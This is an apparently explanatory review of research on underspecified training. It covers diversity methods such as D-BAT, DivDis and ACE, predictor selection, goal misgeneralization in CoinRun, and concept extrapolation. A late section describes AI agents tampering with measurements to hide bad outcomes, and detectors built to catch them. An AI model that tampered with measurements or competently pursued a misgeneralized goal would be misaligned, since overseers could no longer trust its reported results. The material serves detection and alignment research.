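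The ResNet-50 pretrained with labels did best on Waterbirds, where both methods more than doubled its worst-group accuracy. On Office-Home, the vision transformer pretrained with labels reached 75.9% with plain training, more than any other network reached with either method. DivDis made that transformer worse on both datasets. DivDis scored 70.5% on Waterbirds, well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, although the two papers used different builds of the dataset and Benoit and colleagues turned off data augmentation.

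The best network also depends on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class task from CIFAR-10 in which three labeling rules agreed on every training image: the intended rule, one that fully connected networks readily learn, and one that a ResNet-18 readily learns. They chose unlabeled images on which the fully connected network's rule was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. D-BAT reached 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they swapped the roles of these two rules, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively. D-BAT worked well only when the first network's rule conflicted with the intended one throughout the unlabeled data.

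### Why more predictors do not solve the problem

Benoit and colleagues found that training more predictors did little to make up for a worse choice of network. They tested this with the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT predictor scored 57.1% whether there were two or five, because the later ones reached only about 45%. DivDis fell from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five. On Office-Home, D-BAT improved by less than a point and DivDis got worse. DivDis also did worse with much larger sets of up to 64 heads, possibly because its penalty averages over all pairs and becomes hard to minimize.

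The collages of Lee and colleagues are an exception. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 66.5% with two heads to 75.1% with four. Those images contain four planted features, so two heads could not cover them all. Waterbirds has one planted shortcut and one intended feature, so a third head has less left to learn.

Training predictors to disagree cannot guarantee that any of them will be accurate, however many there are. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still label the unlabeled examples in any way. For suitable numbers N of unlabeled examples, Benoit and colleagues constructed 2N − 1 labelings such that each is at most 50% accurate and any two agree on at most half the examples. With four examples whose correct labels are 1111, the labelings are 1100, 1010, 1001, 0011, 0101, 0110 and 0000. Every pair agrees on at most two examples, and no labeling gets more than two right.

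The disagreement penalty pushes a predictor away from the first solution, but the network's inductive biases largely determine which other labeling it learns. Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks from different initializations on a predictor's labels and checked how often they agreed on other images. On CIFAR-10, they agreed on 82% of images for a D-BAT predictor's labels and 81% for a DivDis predictor's, close to the 83% for the true labels and well above the 63% for random ones. This suggests that the predictors had learned regular rules, but they scored only 60.1% and 57.3% on the intended task, so the rules were mostly the wrong ones. On Waterbirds, pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy of DivDis from 28.9% to 81.3% with little change in the agreement rate.

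### Generating the unlabeled data

A designer may have no images from the changed source. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) generated substitutes with a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. The model learned from the same images as the classifiers, in which the features were completely correlated. After very little training, it produced poor images, and after a lot of training, it reproduced the feature combinations in the training set. In between, it produced recognizable images with new combinations, such as a green heart when every training heart had another color.

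They then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks with five different disagreement penalties, using 3,000 generated images. For comparison, they used real images with uncorrelated features. Without a penalty, every network relied mainly on the shortcut. The table shows results for the penalty that moved the most networks away from the shortcut. It gives the percentage of networks that moved and the average percentage accuracy on validation images with the original correlation.

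| Dataset (shortcut) | Moved, real images | Moved, generated images | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes (color) | 16 | 11 | 100 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| UTKFace (ethnicity) | 38 | 23 | 92.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| CelebA (pale skin) | 14 | 9 | 85.7 | 72.4 | 65.0 |

Generated images partly substituted for real ones, but most networks kept relying on the shortcut with either. With generated images, the mutual information penalty from DivDis moved only 6%, 2% and 0% of networks away from the shortcut. The shares of networks that moved also overstate how much the networks learned, because Scimeca and colleagues counted a network as relying on whichever feature gave it the highest accuracy, even if that accuracy was barely above chance. Average accuracy on the features other than the shortcut rose by only 0.5 to 8.2%, depending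 on the dataset and penalty.

### Disagreement at the scale of ImageNet

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, removed the need for separate unlabeled data by applying the D-BAT penalty to difficult training examples. If ℓ_n is the ensemble's loss on example n and ℓ̄ the average loss in its batch, the example's penalty has weight

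ℓ_n / ℓ̄².

An example with four times the average loss gets a weight of 0.8 when the average loss is 5 and a weight of 8 when the average loss is 0.5. The penalty therefore concentrates on hard examples and stays weak until the ensemble has learned the task. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of predictors per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer.

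The main test used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A single network scored 44.7%, while the averaged predictions of a diversified ensemble scored 48.7% with five members and 53.8% with 50. But when the best of five members was chosen using the test labels, ordinary ensembles trained with varied settings did better than the methods designed for diversity. Training for disagreement therefore improved the averaged prediction more than it improved the best single member.

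Strong disagreement on training examples also conflicts with accuracy, a problem that unlabeled data avoid. Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images. The five members of the ensemble that best detected corrupted images usually gave five different answers, and the ensemble classified only 1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Like other methods that rely on hard training examples, this one cannot separate the shortcut from the intended feature when the two are completely correlated.

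*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) applies diversity after training, when a model adapts to unlabeled test images as they arrive. It keeps several adapted versions of the model and compares ways of making them differ. A gradient-based strategy had the highest average accuracy of those compared, on tests that included Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and ImageNet-R.

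## Choosing among predictors that fit the training data equally well

Training for diversity produces several predictors that all fit the training labels, and perhaps only one of them uses the intended feature. Teney and colleagues used oracle selection, which needs all the test labels, and a designer would not have those. Other methods need only a few target labels, or a person who can judge what each predictor responds to. A method that uses neither target labels nor human judgment has to rely on an assumption to choose a predictor.

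### How many labels a choice needs

Suppose there are two classes and one of N predictors is always right. On an example where the predictors disagree, the correct label rules out every predictor that got it wrong. If we can always find an example that splits the remaining predictors in half, log₂N labels are enough, so six labels can identify the right predictor among 64. Five labels cannot guarantee this, because they have only 32 possible outcomes.

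The predictors may not split evenly. If each of the 63 wrong predictors makes a single mistake, on an example that all the others get right, each label rules out at most one of them, and finding the correct predictor takes 63 labels. In that case the choice matters little, because every predictor is correct on almost all examples.

Labeling random examples is less efficient than labeling chosen ones. A predictor that is wrong on a share q of the target examples correctly predicts m random labels with probability (1 − q)^m. Ruling out all 63 wrong predictors with 95% probability takes 11 random labels if q is 0.5 and about 140 if q is 0.05.

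The argument fails if labels can be wrong, because a single wrong label eliminates the right predictor. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, a set of six contains at least one error 47% of the time. The argument also fails if no predictor is fully right, since even the best one will eventually make a mistake and be eliminated. The usual remedy is to keep the predictor with the fewest mistakes.

Counting which predictor is right more often takes more labels. With two predictors and two classes, exactly one predictor is right whenever they disagree. If the better one is right in 70% of these cases, we have a 70% chance of picking it with one label from these cases and a 95% chance with 15. If the two disagree on only a fifth of the target examples, we need to label about 75 random examples to get 15 on which they disagree.

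Lee and colleagues, who introduced DivDis, give a general guarantee for random labels. If the best predictor's error rate is lower than the next best's by Δ, then

m = 2 log(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to find the best predictor with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of predictors matters much less than the gap between them. For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 877 labels for two predictors and 1,570 for 64. The guarantee is very cautious. In the example with 75 random labels, the gap is 0.08 and the formula asks for about 1,370.

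Choosing examples carefully can reduce the number of labels needed, even when no predictor is perfect. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) use agreement and disagreement among existing models to decide which example to label next. After each label, they update the probability that each model is the best. They tested the method on 26 tasks and report that it reduced the labeling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

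### Selecting a head in DivDis

DivDis trains several output heads to make independent predictions on unlabeled target data, then keeps one head. Lee and colleagues propose three ways to choose it.

- **Labels where the heads disagree most.** Rank the unlabeled examples by Σ|f_i(x) − f_j(x)|, the total difference between the heads' predictions. Label the m highest-ranked examples and keep the head with the best accuracy on them.
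- **Random labels.** Label a random sample of target examples. This takes more labels, but a designer can collect them before training.
- **Inspection.** Use Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the image regions with the most influence on a prediction, to compare what the heads respond to.

On the MNIST-CIFAR collages, one label was enough to identify the better of two heads if it came from an example on which the heads disagreed strongly. On completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis, which usually uses 16 labels, had higher worst-group accuracy with 4 than two alternatives had with 128. One alternative added the labeled examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of a plainly trained network. DivDis needed fewer labels than either alternative even when the examples to label were chosen at random. However, it also trained on unlabeled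 target images, which the alternatives did not use.

Selection helps only if the predictors differ in the right way. Selection added only 1.2 percentage points to an ordinary ensemble's worst-group accuracy on the same version of Waterbirds.

Choosing a head by inspection requires no target labels. On a single training collage, Grad-CAM showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, although both gave the same answer. Someone who knows that the photograph is the intended feature can then choose the second head. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison with datasets that already mark where the objects are. But inspection works only if the features occupy different parts of the image, so it could not show whether a head uses a digit's color or its shape.

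These label counts leave out the labels used to tune the training settings. On the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is partial, DivDis reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy when tuned with group labels and 81.0% when tuned on average accuracy. It depended on group labels much less than Just Train Twice, which fell from 86.7% to 62.5% without them. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without.

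### Project and Probe

Selecting one predictor is wasteful if the best solution for the target data combines several. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the frozen representation of a pretrained network and uses the target labels to fit a combination.

1. Using the large training set, find the direction in the representation that best predicts the label. Then find the best direction orthogonal to it, and continue until there are d directions.
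2. Using a small number M of labeled target examples, fit a linear classifier whose only inputs are the positions along these d directions.

Orthogonality is less of a problem here than it was for input gradients. Two orthogonal directions can each mix the shortcut with the intended feature, but the classifier in step 2 can combine them to recover either feature. It can also subtract the shortcut's contribution by giving a direction a negative weight.

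The number of directions involves a trade-off. Let w* be the best linear classifier for the target data and Π_d the projection onto the chosen directions. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the extra error compared with w* is at most about

‖w* − Π_d w*‖ + √(d/M).

The first term is the part of w* that the directions don't capture, and it shrinks as d grows. The second comes from fitting d weights to M examples, and it quadruples when d goes from 1 to 16. If the target data are similar to the training data, one direction may be enough. When a shortcut reverses, the classifier needs more directions and more labels to weight them. On Waterbirds, the earliest directions were closer to the background feature than to the bird feature, but a small set of directions contained both.

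The table gives accuracy in percent on two datasets with natural shifts. Living17 has 17 kinds of animal, with different subtypes in the test data. FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, with test images from Africa. The baseline is a linear probe on the full representation, trained on the same target labels.

| Target labels per class | Living17, linear probe | Living17, Project and Probe | FMoW, linear probe | FMoW, Project and Probe |
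|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

The advantage on Living17 nearly disappears at five labels per class, where random directions also reach 99.2%. Even one label per class requires 17 labels for Living17 and 62 for FMoW. Chen and colleagues also used a separate set of labeled target data to choose d and the other settings and to decide when to stop training, so they used more labels than the table shows. The extra labels matter most for choosing d, because its best value depends on how far the data have shifted, which a designer with only a few labels may not know.

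### Hypothesis reweighting

Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe) keeps all the predictors and changes only how much each one counts. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train 100 heads on a shared network. They add the output of a different fixed, random network to each head, which helps keep the heads from becoming identical. If head k makes L_k mistakes on the labeled target examples, its weight is

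w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).

Three heads with zero, one and two mistakes get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. This is a softer version of the counting argument, because a wrong label reduces the right head's weight relative to the others by a factor of at most 2.7 instead of eliminating the head. Replacing the count of mistakes with cross-entropy removes this protection, because a head that gave the recorded answer a probability of 0.1% would have its weight multiplied by 0.001. On the DoNotAnswer test set, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with counted mistakes but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy.

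The main experiments use reward models trained to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The training data mix the preferences of many people, so different heads can fit the data while reflecting different tastes. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons. Label counts are per type of data in RewardBench, and the last column shows accuracy with the best possible weights, found using the test labels.

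| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

With ten labels, accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with the original models, less than a third of the gain possible with the best weights. Extra labels helped more when the heads were weighted than when one was picked. Accuracy rose from 92.7% with 1 label to 93.7% with 20 under the standard formula, but stayed at 92.9% under a version that put nearly all the weight on a single head.

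Choosing which examples to label made little difference. With 40 labels, random examples gave 88.8%, and examples chosen for uncertainty or disagreement gave 89.0% to 89.8%. The counting argument assumes one predictor is right, so a single well-chosen label can be decisive. Here the best solution is usually a mixture of heads, which may be why no single label mattered as much.

HyRe can only average its existing heads. On four datasets from WILDS, including CivilComments and FMoW, it did no better than equal weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads did not cover the right behavior for those shifts. On Camelyon17's tissue images, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, but the standard deviations were 3.4 and 5.3 points. With more than a handful of labels, fine-tuning the network was more accurate than HyRe on that dataset.

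### Choosing without labels

When a model adapts to unlabeled test images, the usual objective is to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. But entropy does not depend on which class receives the high probability. A model that assigns 99% probability to "cow" and one that assigns 99% to "camel" have the same entropy on the same photograph, so the objective does not favor either one.

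*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* tests this problem directly by running an existing adaptation method, DeYO, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Picking the run with the lowest entropy would have given 34.6% accuracy.

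The paper's method adapts three copies of the model and combines their predictions instead of selecting one hypothesis. It changes only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and uses a penalty to push the copies' input gradients apart. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | One copy (DeYO) | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies, gradient penalty |
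|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Waterbirds | 86.5 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.7 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| VisDA-2021 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

On the first two datasets, about half the gain came simply from using three copies. The Waterbirds figure is average accuracy, which does not show whether the model relied less on the background. The gains also depend on the network. On a mixture of 15 kinds of image corruption, the method reached 61.4% with a vision transformer, compared with 57.8% for the best existing method. With a ResNet-50, it reached 34.4%, below the 38.1% of an older method, SAR. Running three copies takes about three times the computation.

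The copies learn only from images that pass a filter taken from DeYO. An image passes if the model is confident about it and that confidence drops when the image is cut into patches and the patches are shuffled. Shuffling destroys an object's shape but keeps local colors and textures, so the filter favors predictions that depend on shape. This reflects the designer's assumption that shape is more trustworthy than local color and texture.

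Any method that chooses between predictors without labels or inspection must assume that something observable indicates which one is correct, because where they disagree, the unlabeled images are compatible with either being right. Confidence is one candidate, but a classifier that relies on the background can be very confident when it misclassifies a cow on sand. In the HyRe experiments, weighting heads by confidence gave 68.4% accuracy, far below the 83.7% from a majority vote.

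A majority vote relies on predictors making different mistakes. If three predictors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all use the same shortcut, voting doesn't improve accuracy, and if only one of eight uses the intended feature, the other seven can outvote it. Known class proportions can also help. If a designer knows that 30% of the target animals are cows, a predictor that answers "cow" 60% of the time must be wrong on many of them. But this can't distinguish between two predictors that predict the same class proportions.

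### Abstaining or asking a person

A designer can also keep all the predictors and answer only when they agree. If one of them is always right, every unanimous answer is correct, even if nobody knows which predictor that is. The drawback is the number of examples left unanswered. An animal classifier and a background classifier would abstain on 5% of photographs if 5% showed an animal in an unusual place. Adding predictors never reduces the number of abstentions. The ensemble that Rubinstein and colleagues found best at detecting corrupted images would almost never answer, because its members rarely agreed.

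A system that abstains when its predictors disagree can ask a person for the correct label and discard the predictors that got it wrong. Each correct answer rules out at least one predictor, so N predictors require at most N − 1 questions. The system could instead predict the majority label and receive the correct one afterwards. With two classes, each mistake then rules out at least half of the remaining predictors, so 64 predictors lead to at most six mistakes. Asking first makes sense where a mistake does more harm than a delay, for example when a radiologist can read the X-rays on which two predictors disagree. Researchers have also studied cautious policies for agents in the video game CoinRun.

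Both strategies fail if every predictor relies on the same shortcut, because the predictors then agree on the wrong answer and the system never asks for the correct one. Noisy answers cause the same problem here as in the counting argument, so a practical system would lower a predictor's weight after a mistake instead of discarding it. Abstaining removes the need to choose a predictor in advance, but the training method must still produce at least one predictor that uses the intended feature.

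## Concept extrapolation and goal misgeneralization

The problem of choosing between equally good predictors also arises in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Rewards take the place of labels, and two different goals can earn the same reward in every training situation. If the agent then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach very bad outcomes.

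### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they later moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

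"Get the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward in every training level, so this is a case of complete correlation in reinforcement learning. Going right is apparently easier to learn. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Exceptions do not always help so quickly. In another game, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

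The CoinRun agent had also learned more than one wrong goal. Its network has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it went through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so at least three goals fitted the training levels, including the intended one of collecting the coin.

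An agent that misses the coin could also just be playing badly. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behavior. If τ is the sequence of states and actions, the probability of τ under the goal-directed explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where R ranges over possible reward functions and η(R) is the prior probability of each. A similar sum over policies with no goal gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization means that the true reward is low but p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that walked to the goal's old position. A policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when started elsewhere received 7%. The sums are too large to compute in complex environments.

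### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the founders of Aligned AI, see goal misgeneralization as one case of a wider problem they call model splintering, in which the world changes so much that the features behind a concept no longer occur together. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use death as an example in *Concept Extrapolation*. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. After surgeons learned to transplant hearts, a person whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day, and the usual definition became brain death. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

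Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to a new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues call this value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a reward function. In CoinRun, the system would form "get the coin" and "go right" as candidate goals once it saw levels where the two differ. It could then act cautiously, in a way that serves both goals, or ask a person which is correct.

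There are usually many more than two candidate ways to extend a classification. In Filan's 2022 interview, *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images of two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of ways to extend the classification. Unlabeled images narrow them down. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if some images show a zero above a one, or between the left and right halves of a digit if those halves vary separately. The system can therefore form the right candidates only if it has seen the relevant features vary separately or can predict that they will.

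### The HappyFaces benchmark

In 2022, Aligned AI released an image benchmark for forming candidate classifiers, described in the post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabeled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, and the benchmark tests them on equal numbers of each combination. Two classifiers that both classify by the word would average 75% accuracy, because one would always be right and the other only half the time.

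The mix rate is the share of unlabeled images in which the word and the expression conflict. It equals 1 − r, where r is the share of matching images used in the earlier discussion of D-BAT and DivDis. A low mix rate makes the task harder because fewer images separate the features. The benchmark's two measures are the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy and the average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%. Aligned AI's own method, unpublished at the time, reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over that range. The post compares this method with DivDis, which works best at a mix rate of about 50%.

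In the comments, a reader named Koen objected that the task is closer to clustering than to handling changed data. An algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four clusters and use the labeled images to identify two of them. There are two ways to assign the other two clusters to "happy" and "sad", which gives the two classifiers. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model of monitoring a deployed system, where such a tool would help engineers notice when features stop occurring together. Koen accepted this framing, but the objection still limits what a high score means, because the clustering method depends on the data having exactly two planted features and four distinct combinations, and most real data lack that structure.

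Another reader asked what would stop people from cropping each image to the face or the word. Aligned AI answered by asking people not to, since cropping uses a person's knowledge of which features matter. Koen pointed out that a company buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge.

### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used Aligned AI's ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to get a *CoinRun* agent to collect the coin in new levels where it had been moved, without any reward from those levels.

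1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end. ACE received examples of situations that did or did not earn reward. Each example consisted of the last two images of the game, with a gray bar whose shade showed the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly to the right. It saved images from the first 50 time steps of each and received no reward.
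3. ACE compared these images with the training examples and produced two candidate reward functions. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right end and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose R₁.
5. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

A second version, the prudent agent, skipped the human choice and maximized the average of R₀ and R₁. Going right but ignoring the coin earns only half the possible reward under this average, so the agent has a reason to get the coin too. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

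| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent picks up the coin by accident. The standard agent picked it up only 3.6 percentage points more often, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to its avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they examined, the standard agent passed the coin and jumped against the right-hand wall until time ran out, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

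The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't compare it with an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins, so these misses could come from errors in R₁ or from the difficulty of the game. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practiced on levels with moved coins, though only for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. Training another agent on R₀ in the same levels would have shown how much the practice mattered. For the prudent agent, the paper reports only the share of levels where it got the coin, not how often it achieved both goals.

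Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary. They do not specify its loss function or the network that computes the rewards, and they do not explain how it arrives at two candidates rather than some other number. An outside group could not reproduce the result from the paper alone. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending. Armstrong told Kahn that the method already made good progress with half as many unlabeled examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none in advance.

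### Asking for disagreement on only some examples

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the ACE method and its loss function in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They tested it on classification instead of CoinRun, so it may differ from the version that played CoinRun.

This version of ACE trains two predictors that fit the labeled data and disagree on some of the unlabeled data. It can handle unlabeled data in which the features conflict only occasionally. D-BAT (Pagliardini et al.) and DivDis (Lee et al.) are poorly suited to such data. At a mix rate of 10%, a correct pair of animal and background predictors with 90% confidence has a D-BAT penalty of 1.56, far above the minimum. The pair's mutual information is 0.37 if both features divide the photographs evenly, so DivDis also pushes the predictors away from the correct pair.

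ACE instead encourages disagreement where it is already most plausible. The designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With a bound of 0.1, for example, at least six photographs in an unlabeled batch of 64 should produce disagreement.

1. For each photograph, compute the probability that the first predictor answers 0 and the second answers 1, and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the three photographs with the highest probability for each kind of disagreement.
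3. Train both predictors to be more confident in those answers, and leave the other 58 photographs out of the disagreement loss.

If the selected disagreement is 0 from the first predictor and 1 from the second, the loss on that photograph is

−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1).

This is 0.21 at 90% confidence and approaches zero as the predictors become certain. The correct pair can therefore have almost no loss even though its predictors agree on nine photographs out of ten. Requiring confidence also prevents the predictors from meeting the target through many small differences in probability.

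Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair minimizes the ACE loss if the lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true share. The correct pair minimizes the D-BAT and DivDis losses at only one mix rate each. The result for ACE does not guarantee that training will find the correct pair, because other pairs may have an equally low loss. In plain training, for example, every pair that fits the labels minimizes the loss, including the correct one.

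A bound that is too high causes the same problem that D-BAT has. With a bound of 0.5 and a true mix rate of 0.1, the loss selects 32 of 64 photographs, even though only about six contain a real conflict. Daniels and colleagues reduce this problem by starting the bound at zero and raising it steadily during training, which helped substantially for the 0.5 bound at low mix rates.

The methods were compared at different mix rates on six datasets with complete correlation, including MNIST-CIFAR and altered versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The measure was how well the two predictors together recovered both features. ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its bound was below but fairly close to the true mix rate.

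They also used the original Waterbirds dataset, where the correlation is partial. Both predictors were trained only on bird labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the number after ACE is its lower bound. The scores depend on oracle use of the test data.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
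| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 was about as good as DivDis at recognizing birds, given that the worst-group accuracy of DivDis varied by 8 points between runs. ACE was clearly better at recognizing backgrounds, which matters for concept extrapolation because a designer may not know in advance which feature is the intended one. With a bound of 0.1, ACE had lower worst-group accuracy than DivDis, so a bound that is too cautious can also reduce accuracy.

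To choose the bound without target labels, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several values and keeping the highest one that does not make the validation loss much worse. This loss includes the unlabeled data, and for ACE it tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. By contrast, runs with lower loss on the labeled data alone tended to do worse on the test. However, the procedure takes many training runs, and the researchers used the true mix rates and test results to decide how much worse the loss could get. They list sensitivity to the bound as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations.

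### Detecting tampered measurements with language models

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models, in a task closer to goal misgeneralization than classifying bird photographs. Suppose people judge an AI agent's work by a set of measurements, and the agent can sometimes alter them to hide a bad outcome. In a trusted set of examples, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit every label equally well. In a second set of harder examples, some good measurements are fake, and a detector has to separate them from the real ones.

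The experiments used two small models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B, each on its own dataset. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, and ACE had a lower bound of 0.1. Agents in these datasets never tampered when the outcome was good, so it made sense for the predictors to disagree in only one way. ACE therefore trained one predictor to output "good" and the other "bad" on the selected examples. The predictor trained to output "bad" is the one meant to track the outcome, so there was no need to choose between the two afterwards.

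An existing method that looks for evidence of tampering was the best detector on both datasets, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first dataset. On the second, ACE scored lower than this method but well above two simpler baselines. DivDis beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE.

The best detector learns from failed tampering, where some measurements contradict others. ACE doesn't use these contradictions, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it might still work against an agent skilled enough never to leave any, but testing this would require data without failed attempts. They also warn that the untrusted examples are harder in general, so the predictors may disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering.

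### Concept extrapolation as a defense for more capable systems

Armstrong regards concept extrapolation as central to aligning powerful AI, because training data will never cover every situation in which a goal has to apply. For example, if an AI gets high reward for videos of happy people, the goal "produce videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly. "Make people happy" fits less directly, but Armstrong expects a system with a good model of the world to find it easily, since happy people explain the videos much better than stock prices do. Once the system has both goals as candidates, a person could choose the second or the system could act cautiously. Armstrong says that having the right candidate is a bigger challenge than choosing it. Armstrong strongly believes that such candidates are easy to find, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

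Classification experiments give some reason for doubt. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge the other fundamental limitation of the ACE loss, which is that predictors can satisfy it by disagreeing about unrelated features. Training more predictors may not help either, since Benoit and colleagues found that extra predictors did little to make up for a poor choice of network. The researchers knew which two candidates they wanted in HappyFaces and CoinRun, but nobody has a corresponding list for a goal such as human flourishing.

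The system must also encounter the new situation early enough to gather unlabeled examples before a mistake does serious harm. The CoinRun agent could explore 50 unfamiliar levels because mistakes there did no harm. A robot among people, or a system whose first mistake is irreversible, could not gather examples this way. Aligned AI's long-term aim is to form the candidates from a single unfamiliar image, or even from a predicted one.

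A sudden gain in ability would leave even less time. Soares argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalize much further than its alignment. He suggests that much of the gain may come from outside training, as human knowledge grew through culture instead of genes, so corrections made during training would not keep up. Armstrong responds that a more capable system has a better model of the world, and that its goals should be extended whenever that model changes. If this worked, each gain in ability would prompt the system to reconsider its goals. The CoinRun experiment tests only one such change, in a game whose rules stayed the same.

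A person or the system must also choose among the candidates. Armstrong sees asking a person as a stopgap for current systems, and suggests that a more advanced system could combine the candidates cautiously. One way is to add their logarithms, which builds in diminishing returns. If a system can divide ten units of effort between two goods, the average of the two amounts is the same for every split, even ten and zero, but the sum of their logarithms is highest at an even split and falls without limit as either amount approaches zero.

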